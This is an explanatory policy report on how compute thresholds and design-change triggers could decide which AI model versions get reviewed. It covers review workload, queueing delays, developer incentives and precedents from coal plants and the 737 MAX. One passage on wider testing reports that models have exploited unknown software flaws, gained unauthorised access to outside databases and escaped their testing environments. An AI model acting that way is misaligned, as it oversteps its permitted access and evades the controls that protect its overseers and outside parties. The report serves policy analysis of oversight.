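# Compute Thresholds and Design-Change Triggers for AI Oversight

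## What counts as a model version, and what a review trigger does

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once its developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. A design-change trigger is a rule that applies when a developer makes a particular kind of change, such as adopting a new training method or giving a model a new kind of access. Regulators use these rules to pick out the few new models and changes they should hear about or examine. The first compute threshold came with US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order upon entering office. The European Union included a threshold in its AI Act, adopted in June 2024.

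Oversight rules need review triggers because developers keep training a model, patching it and connecting it to other software long after its first release, and any of these steps can change what it can do. A rule that requires review of every new model is therefore incomplete until someone decides what counts as "new".

### How a model comes into being

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides model development into six stages, from collecting and cleaning data to updating the model after release.

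Pre-training, the first large training run, comes right after the data work. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that a hardware failure does not destroy a month of work. A checkpoint from halfway through the run is a complete model that anyone with the file could run, though it would perform worse than the finished one.

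Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so one base model passes through many intermediate states before anyone outside the company uses it. A developer or customer can also fine-tune one copy of the base model for legal work and another for customer service, which gives the two copies different weights and behaviour.

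Distillation produces a more distant kind of descendant. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student has its own weights and often its own structure, but much of its skill comes from the teacher. Distillation can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones.

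Other changes don't alter the weights. Developers add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan over many steps, keep notes, browse the web or operate a computer. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

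The broadest definition of a model version is any state of a model that differs from an earlier one in its weights or in the system built around it. Every checkpoint, fine-tuned copy and student model counts, and so does adding a tool. Lawmakers have usually wanted a narrower definition. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines with an earlier draft, anything the original provider later does to a model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new one. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a compute threshold instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 x 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, and fine-tuning with less would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. The same fine-tuning could therefore legally create a new model in one jurisdiction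 and only modify an existing one in another.

### Training compute and the 6ND formula

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers stored in floating-point form. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week.

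Nobody has to watch the chips to get a usable figure. For language models, researchers estimate training compute (C) from two quantities that a developer knows before it starts:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split training text. The 6 is approximately how many operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

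Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters to process any given token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared this shortcut with a fuller count of the operations and found that the two were nearly equal whatever share of the parameters was active, and that the gap shrank as models grew. The comparison used only one fairly short text length, 2,048 tokens, so the result may not hold for very long inputs.

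A compute estimate for reinforcement learning has to include more than the weight updates, because the model must generate answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds the compute for three steps: generating the answers, running a reference copy of the model over them for comparison, and updating the weights. The first two steps each take one pass through the model, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, and the update takes the usual 6. The total is about 10 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

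Two developers can apply the same formula honestly and report totals that are not comparable if they count different training stages. The technical report for a small model, *Limite 1B* (2026), calls its own 6ND figure "an estimate, not a measured total". That figure includes pre-training, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning, and the figures the report quotes for rival models cover different stages.

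### One developer, five changes

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a language model called Lark with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (2 x 10^13), or 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP. This would take 10,000 A100 chips nearly thirteen weeks at full rated speed, and longer in practice, since chips seldom reach that speed.

Over the following year Larkfield makes five changes.

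| Change | Effect on Lark's weights | Added training compute | Share of the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Altered | 10^22 FLOP | 0.04% |
| Reinforcement-learning round | Altered | 10^25 FLOP | 42% |
| Persistent memory | None | None | 0% |
| Small model trained on Lark's outputs | None; the small model has its own | 3 x 10^24 FLOP | 12.5% |
| Live internet access for internal agents | None | None | 0% |

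The safety patch is a short round of fine-tuning on about 8 billion tokens, done after users find a way to get harmful instructions out of Lark. The reinforcement-learning round is much bigger, corresponding to about 5 trillion tokens of practice answers by the accounting above. A regulator who counted only the updates to the weights would record 6 x 10^24 FLOP for it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described fine-tuning as usually taking about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Larkfield's round uses a far larger share, in line with the shift towards post-training since then.

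Persistent memory lets Lark store notes about a user or a project and read them back weeks later. The small model could have 25 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, which would take 3 x 10^24 FLOP. The last change gives open internet access to agents, which are copies of Lark that carry out long tasks for Larkfield's own staff. The public never uses these agents and may not know they exist.

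The table's last column is a poor guide to how much each change matters. The patch uses a trivial amount of compute and probably makes Lark safer. Internet access uses no training compute, but it is the change that lets the model's errors reach computers outside the company.

### Notification, evaluation and approval

People who call for "oversight" of such changes may have quite different duties in mind, and the costs differ enormously.

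Notification is the lightest requirement a review trigger can impose. The developer tells the regulator about a training run or a model and carries on without waiting for permission. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a duty in the Federal Register (2024), under the executive order that Trump later revoked. Companies would have reported every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the agency would have asked its questions after the first notice.

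The proposal estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across about 15 companies, a figure the technology trade association CCIA (2024) quoted in its comments. That is about 330 hours per company, or two months of one employee's time, which is very little compared with the cost of a large training run. CCIA still objected that quarterly reports were too frequent, both for the companies and for an agency that would have to read them quickly, and asked for one or two a year.

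Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. The developer, a regulator or an outside evaluator may run the tests. Heim and Koessler argue that a thorough evaluation should apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to draw out the model's full capabilities, so evaluators have to do some training themselves. They also warn that re-measuring compute for every fine-tuned version, and perhaps repeating the reports and evaluations too, would be "extremely burdensome". An evaluation does not by itself stop a release, and what happens after a bad result depends on the rest of the law.

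An approval requirement blocks a release until the regulator consents. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme for AI modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. An AI developer would apply for permission before training a model, supplying details of the model and estimates of how its capabilities would progress. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to satisfy each one. After the experiments and the regulator's checks, the developer would receive a document stating the conditions under which it could deploy the model.

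The argument for going this far rests on cases where a notice would not have prevented the harm. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have learned from a notification that the product existed, but not that it contained a poison. A toxicity test would have revealed the poison, but the firm would have run one only if it had been required to show the results before sale. Congress imposed that requirement the next year.

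Requiring approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and amendments in 1962 extended that to 180. A wait that long for Larkfield's safety patch would leave the known flaw in place for half a year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) therefore reserves licensing, its version of approval, for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It gives a reason to license development as well as deployment: thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before the company releases it.

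### A cheap filter, then a closer look

Since the duties differ so much in cost, a regulator can ask for something cheap from many developers and use what it learns to decide who must do more. The first step needs a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and those who exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny. The quantity could also be a company's headcount, a model's score on a test of hacking skill or its number of commercial users.

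Such thresholds are common outside AI. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration and does a fuller study only if they do. In each case the number is a rough proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides them at a single point, so some cases just below it will always closely resemble cases just above it.

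Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or final duties should rest on a more precise measure. Training compute is crude, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, so it suits the first stage, in which the developer notifies the regulator and has the model evaluated. In the second stage, the evaluation results determine which safeguards the law will require. Heim and Koessler would also allow a few precautions at the first stage, provided that the developer can drop them if the evaluation shows they are unnecessary.

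Lark, at 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Under a two-stage rule with the European threshold, Larkfield would report and evaluate the model. If the tests showed that Lark gave real help to someone planning a cyberattack, the regulator could require stronger safeguards. If they showed no such help, Larkfield would have lost some staff time and the cost of the tests.

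A filter can also miss a model it should catch, and that error is harder to repair. The small model trained on Lark's outputs, at 3 x 10^24 FLOP, falls below both thresholds, so a rule based only on compute would never send it to the second stage, however well it performed. Such a rule would also miss the addition of memory or internet access, because neither adds to the compute it measures. To catch these additions, a regulator needs a trigger based on the kind of change the developer has made rather than on a number. Wrongly including a model requires a report and some testing, while a wrongly excluded model is never examined, so there is a good case for making the first filter broad, as long as the duties attached to it stay light.

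## Estimating the workload and delay of reviewing every version

A broad, light first filter is worth having only if a full review of every version would take too much time or money. That depends on how many versions developers produce in a year and how much skilled work each review takes. The number of versions depends on how "version" is defined, and evaluators seldom publish their staffing or costs, so any estimate must combine a few public figures with assumptions.

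### How many versions there are

Named releases are the easiest to count. Anthropic released seven models in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. But one launch can contain several models. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that the July 2026 launch included Sol, the most capable model; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The launch also added two settings. "Max" gives a model more time to reason and check its approach, and "ultra" coordinates several agents working in parallel. If every model can run with either setting or with neither, a regulator could count the launch as one version, three or nine.

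Suppose five leading developers each release eight models a year, for a total of 40 models. Larkfield's five changes turned one model into six versions. If a developer's own staff also use four unfinished versions of each model before its launch, each model has ten versions, and the five developers produce 400 versions a year. The multipliers are invented, and the total is probably low because it leaves out nearly all the checkpoints saved during training.

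Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, add far more. In 2023, within months of Meta's release of Llama 2, a search for its name on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, returned 3,276 models. Many were compressed copies with no capabilities beyond the original's. By April 2025, Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models that developers had made from its Qwen family. Even a one-day check of each would occupy about 450 people for a year. Regulators therefore can't review every derivative. They can examine the original model, allowing for what other people might fine-tune it to do, and perhaps examine a few derivatives more closely.

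### What one review takes

The nearest thing to an official estimate of how long a review takes is the time governments have asked for. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

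Vetted partners then get the model before the public does. OpenAI announced on 26 June that only these partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026), and released it to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later. A full 30 days of government access followed by 13 days with partners would take about six weeks, a reasonable assumption for the length of one thorough review.

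Elapsed time is a poor measure of labour. If eight specialists work on a review for those six weeks, and each costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the review costs about $280,000. The staffing and pay figures are assumptions, but the work clearly requires skill, and evaluators need unusual access. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that AI companies give government testers versions with reduced safety guardrails, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do.

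Six weeks of such work would still leave some questions open. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but that level and the one below it are not yet feasible.

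The US government's testing record gives a rough check on these numbers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. If all the evaluations came after that, it averaged about 23 a year. Some evaluations may have covered a single topic, such as hacking, so the number of models it has examined thoroughly could be much lower.

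### The queue

A team that takes six weeks over each review can finish 52/6, or about 8.7, in a year. If versions arrived at perfectly even intervals, slightly more than six weeks apart, none would have to wait. In practice they bunch together, because developers choose their own launch dates. Queueing theory offers a simple formula for the average time from submission to result, assuming that submissions arrive at random and that reviews vary in length:

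W = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are in versions per year. W is in years and includes the review itself. With a capacity of 8.7, it gives these results:

| Versions arriving per year | Share of the team's time in use | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 11 weeks |
| 6 | 69% | 20 weeks |
| 7 | 81% | 31 weeks |
| 8 | 92% | 78 weeks |

At seven versions a year, the team is idle for almost a fifth of the time, but a developer waits an average of 31 weeks for a six-week review. This is because several versions sometimes arrive together, and the team can't use earlier idle time to review them. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that review times vary a lot. If each review took exactly six weeks, the average delay would be about 9 weeks at four versions a year and 19 weeks at seven, so it would still grow much faster than the number of submissions.

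Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing. Ten teams can complete about 87 reviews a year. If 400 versions arrive each year, the backlog grows by about 313 a year. Clearing the first year's backlog would take the teams 3.6 years, even if developers submitted nothing new. Keeping pace would take 47 teams, or 376 specialists, and keeping the wait short would take more.

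If a quick check passes only one version in ten on to full review, the ten teams receive 40 versions a year, an average of four each. If each team serves its own group of developers, the average time to a result is the 11 weeks in the table. If all ten teams share one queue, only about 2% of submissions have to wait for a team, and the average is just over six weeks. The quick checks add comparatively little work, since 400 of them a year, at one working day each, would occupy about two people.

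*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay Transformer published in late 2024, responded to California governor Gavin Newsom shortly after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks. The essay argued that regulators who gave up thresholds and measured dangerous capabilities directly would have to run slow, expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that nobody had reason to think dangerous. It added that many start-ups could not afford these evaluations, and that a compute threshold that rose over time would limit testing to a handful of large developers.

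The essay was about new models, but counting later versions as well strengthens its point about workload, because this multiplies the number of reviews without adding qualified evaluators. Whether the filter should be training compute is a separate question. The essay rejected the number of users and the money spent on a model as weaker guides to performance, and objected that many alternative measures are available only after release. It also conceded that the threshold might have to account for reinforcement learning or the computation used to run a model. Any filter that removes nine in ten versions shortens the wait equally, even if it removes versions that should have been reviewed.

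### What delay does

For most new products, a delay costs the developer sales and keeps something useful from customers. A delayed safety patch also leaves people exposed to a known danger. If Larkfield's patch waited 31 weeks, the flaw in Lark would stay open for those seven months. If ten teams received 400 versions a year and reviewed them in order of arrival, a patch submitted at the end of the first year would wait behind more than three years of other work.

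A regulator could review patches before other versions. It would then have to tell a patch from a new capability before examining either, and compute use would not distinguish them, because a short round of fine-tuning takes about the same amount for both. It could also let developers release patches at once and review them afterwards. That would protect users from the old flaw but expose them to any new one, and it would give up the principle that every version needs review before use.

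Evaluators could also shorten a long backlog by doing less work on each version. If ten teams cut their reviews from six weeks to one, they could complete 520 a year, enough for all 400 versions. But they would then spend no more time on Lark's internet access than on its trivial patch. They would first drop experiments that need fine-tuning or long simulated tasks, although these are the tests most likely to reveal a capability that ordinary use does not.

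Long queues also make the results less useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as users change their behaviour. A result that arrives after 31 weeks may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues recommend attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when an important assumption stops being true. They also recommend periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast, and reviews after major events such as a release or a serious incident. For example, a developer's software settings might be checked every hour and its safety culture every year.

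### Filing and testing before release in China and the United States

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of which completed the process that year. If each review took one team six weeks, 238 filings a year would need 28 teams. China manages the volume partly because providers do much of the testing themselves, and because much of that testing checks whether the model produces forbidden content, which is easier to sample than skill at hacking.

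The filing covers a service, so a new version does not automatically need a new filing. Under technical requirements published in 2024, providers had to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. A company that builds an application on an already filed model can usually register the application with a local office, which is a simpler procedure. The measures do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public. If Larkfield operated in China, its public chatbot would need a filing, but giving internet access to agents used only by its own staff would not.

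The American arrangement is voluntary and has two overlapping parts. The first is CAISI's set of agreements with developers. NIST, the government standards institute that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, five developers have agreements.

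The second is Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to devise a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. Developers can ask the government whether a model in development would qualify, and if it does, they can offer the 30 days of access. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

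So the United States adopted the direct measurement of capability that Transformer had warned against, but it didn't have to measure every model because participation is voluntary and few companies build models at that level. A compulsory version would need a rule for deciding who has to submit a model.

The first case showed how burdensome even a voluntary review can be. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and shared the details of its chosen partners with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The review ran through CAISI and involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US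 government approval*). OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, which is some evidence that the review was useful. But two cabinet members could not give this much attention to 40 versions a year, let alone 400.

OpenAI said at the time that this degree of government access should not become a permanent standard, because it kept useful tools from developers, businesses and security professionals. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access.

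The order does not mention updated versions, so a developer cannot tell whether a patch or another round of reinforcement learning on a covered model requires a new assessment and another 30 days. The detailed framework may settle this, but the White House did not publish it when it announced on 3 August that the text was final, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. If "all" included later versions, the NSA would have the same workload as in the unfiltered queue.

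Proposals to make the process more trustworthy would lengthen it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess models before the agencies decide. It acknowledges that this step would take time and resources but considers it manageable, since the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That seems right for a few models a year, but with hundreds, models would have to queue for this assessment too.

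Other governments could share the review work. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a newspaper account that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and reversed that request in October 2026. Two institutes can divide the work if each accepts the other's results. If each insists on its own full review, the developer faces two queues and the world's few evaluators do much of the work twice.

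### The case for testing everything

The argument for wider scrutiny is that models can behave dangerously before release. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A model in a testing environment may be months from release, so a review limited to finished products would come after such an incident. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audits to cover the systems a company uses internally, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

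Based on this record, California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law, but California has begun to increase the supply of reviewers. Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of two recently signed acts, one setting a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors.

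Cost is a weak objection to the plan. At $280,000 each, 400 full reviews would cost about $110 million a year. Transformer, arguing for the other side, put the cost of developing one frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers could therefore pay for all 400 reviews with less than they spend on a single model. If a filter instead exempts 360 versions a year from full review and one in a hundred of those is dangerous, three or four dangerous versions go into use each year without a full review, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

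The shortage of people is a better objection, but the shortage may not last. Evaluators can automate much of the routine work, and a fixed set of automated tests gets cheaper to run as models get cheaper. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens and cost less to run than earlier leading models. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures automated wherever feasible, partly so that auditors can repeat them each time a system changes.

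The queue calculation also wrongly favours the filter by treating every version as if the evaluators had never seen anything like it. An evaluator who stays with one developer through training already knows the model and can concentrate on what has changed. Suppose the 40 new models each get a full six-week review, and the other 360 versions each get two days of automated tests and expert checking. The full reviews would take 240 team-weeks and the short ones 144. Ten teams have 520 team-weeks in a year, so the same ten teams that fell behind by 313 versions could examine all 400 in 384 team-weeks. Larkfield's safety patch would need two days of work instead of six weeks.

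This is the best answer to the queue problem, but it depends on the short check working. Giving Lark's internal agents live internet access, for example, does not change the weights, so repeating the old tests in a sealed environment would give much the same results, even though the agents could now reach other companies' computers. A competent evaluator would notice this and ask for a longer review. The plan's 136 spare team-weeks are enough for 22 such reviews a year, or about 6 percent of the 360 later versions, and the queue would grow long well before the teams reached that limit. Ten teams can therefore test every version only if a two-day check can safely clear about 19 in 20 of the later ones.

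## Predicting how developers respond when every change needs approval

The queue estimates used a fixed number of submissions. In practice, the number would depend on the wait, because a developer that expects to wait 31 weeks can make fewer changes, or make them without telling the regulator. No major jurisdiction requires approval for every change to an AI model, so nobody can yet observe what developers would do. A simple calculation gives a prediction. Power plants and airliners offer some evidence on whether it is right, because changes to their existing designs have long triggered rules.

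### What a developer gains by avoiding review

A developer that skips a review keeps the profit it would have lost while waiting, but risks a penalty. Skipping pays when

V × T > p × F

V is the weekly profit from the change, T is the wait in weeks, p is the chance that the regulator finds out, and F is the penalty if it does.

Suppose Larkfield's reinforcement-learning round would earn an extra $5 million a week. At the 11-week average wait that a well-staffed regulator might manage, complying costs $55 million. If Larkfield has a one-in-five chance of getting caught and the fine is $100 million, the expected penalty is $20 million, so skipping the review leaves the company $35 million better off. The break-even wait is four weeks. The review alone takes six, so Larkfield would gain by skipping it even if there were no queue. If the wait were 31 weeks, only a fine above $775 million would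 deter the company. A check lasting two working days would cost about $2 million in lost profit, and Larkfield would comply.

The formula leaves a lot out. Many companies obey laws they could profit from breaking, and a developer caught hiding a change would lose customers and the goodwill of officials it has to deal with again. The formula is more useful for predicting which way behaviour will shift as waits grow than what any one company will do.

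It also covers only changes that the developer badly wants to make. Larkfield's safety patch earns it almost nothing. Suppose the patch saves Larkfield $10,000 a week in complaints and staff time, prevents $1 million a week in harm to the public, and will be useful for 30 weeks, until a new model replaces Lark. After an 11-week wait, it has 19 useful weeks left, worth $190,000 to Larkfield. If Larkfield has to pay for the review, estimated earlier at $280,000, it is better off dropping the patch, and the public suffers $19 million in harm that the patch would have prevented. Larkfield has hidden nothing and broken no approval rule, so raising the fine for unreviewed changes would not change its decision.

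### The likely responses

Outright concealment is the crudest way to avoid a review, and a company's lawyers will usually prefer something legal or at least arguable.

The developer can avoid review by describing a change as minor, since nearly every approval rule ends up exempting trivial changes and the developer knows best what a change does. Larkfield, for example, might call its reinforcement-learning round "routine tuning". Honest descriptions leave evaluators more time for important work, but a dishonest one lets a capability reach the public without anyone outside the company having examined it, while the regulator's record still looks complete.

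A developer can save changes up for one large release. If Larkfield submitted all five of its changes at once, one review would replace five, the queue would shorten for everybody, and evaluators would see how the changes work together. But a patch that was ready in January might not reach users until September, when the memory feature is released. If the combined version behaved strangely, the evaluators would have to work out which of the five changes was the cause.

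Leaving a known fault unfixed is worse than either of these, since the public bears the risk and gets nothing in return.

Keeping a model for internal use is harder to judge. If developers need approval only at release, they can legally let their own staff use their newest model for months without it. The public is safer from misuse by outsiders, who can't reach the model. But Larkfield's internal agents have live internet access, so their mistakes can reach other people's computers even when Lark isn't on sale. A rule that covered internal use would close the legal gap, but internal use is the hardest for a regulator to observe.

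Finally, the developer can release the model in other countries first. Users in the stricter country then avoid the model's direct errors but go without a useful product. The delay gives them little protection against a criminal abroad who uses the model to attack computers in their country.

A compute threshold would also let developers avoid review by training a model just below it. Some avoidance is welcome, because the law is meant to make developers abandon dangerous features that would never pass review.

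### What owners of old power plants did

American coal power provides the longest record. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the sulphur dioxide that new plants could emit, and amendments in 1977 effectively required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust. Existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them. A major modification brought the plant into New Source Review, a permit process that could hold it to the standards for new plants.

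Congress defined a modification as "any physical change" or change in operation that increased a plant's emissions. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) note in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* that this definition, read literally, would have covered virtually any maintenance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" and required a significant net increase in emissions. So the programme began with something close to a review of every change, and the agency had to narrow it. The agency and the industry then argued for decades about what counted as routine.

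Owners had a strong reason to stay on the exempt side. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. The maximum fine for a violation was about $25,000 a day, or $9 million a year, so a $100 million scrubber cost as much as eleven years of fines. Before 1998 the EPA had never enforced the rule vigorously. With p close to zero, the formula predicts that owners would either make large changes without reporting them or not make them at all.

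The EPA believed that many utilities had modified their plants without submitting the changes for review. In November 1999 the government began suing utilities over these modifications, some of them 15 to 20 years old, and by the end of 2000 it had named 46 plants. The utilities answered that they had done ordinary maintenance and that the agency had redefined the term. Both sides could have been sincere, because the boundary between maintenance and modification had never been clear. An AI developer that calls a change minor may also believe what it says.

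There is better statistical evidence that owners avoided making changes. List, McHone and Millimet (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and more than 2,200 about closing them. The data covered New York State from 1980 to 1990, according to Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*. List and his coauthors compared counties that failed national air-quality standards, where going through the review generally cost more, with counties that met them. Plants in the failing counties were less likely to be modified, and the rule did little to hasten the closure of old, dirty plants. Counties with bad air may differ in other ways that discourage investment, so the comparison can't perfectly isolate the rule's effect.

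Bushnell and Wolfram instead compared coal plants with and without scrubbers, using records from more than 300 plants before and during the years of strict enforcement, 1998 to 2002. A review posed little financial risk to plants with scrubbers, because they already had the most expensive equipment it could require. In one version of the analysis, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the others. In several other versions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Investment seems to have recovered after 2002, once the government had signalled that it would relax enforcement.

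The drop in investment did less damage than the industry had predicted. The National Coal Council had called the rule the greatest current barrier to efficiency at existing plants, and some real cases supported its complaint. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a design that would have burned fuel more efficiently. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level. Across the whole sample, though, Bushnell and Wolfram found no measurable loss of fuel efficiency at the plants at risk, and could rule out a loss as large as 1 percent. The published version of the study, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), also reports lower investment but no discernible effect on emissions. Bushnell and Wolfram suspected that much of the industry's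 rhetoric was meant to undermine the programme while the lawsuits were pending.

Exempting old plants in the first place probably did more harm. Congress had expected them to retire after about 30 years, yet Bialek and colleagues estimate that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. They compared exempt boilers with those under the stricter rules and found that exemption added about 800 operating hours a year and raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points. The exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less each year if the rules had applied to them. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that keeps selling an old approved model with known faults because approval for a better one takes too long.

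### A new function that Boeing did not emphasise

The power-plant studies measure averages over hundreds of sites. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows in detail how one company handled a single change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original, in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate.

MCAS, a new software feature on the MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the aircraft to the airflow. On 29 October 2018, faulty readings triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control and crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

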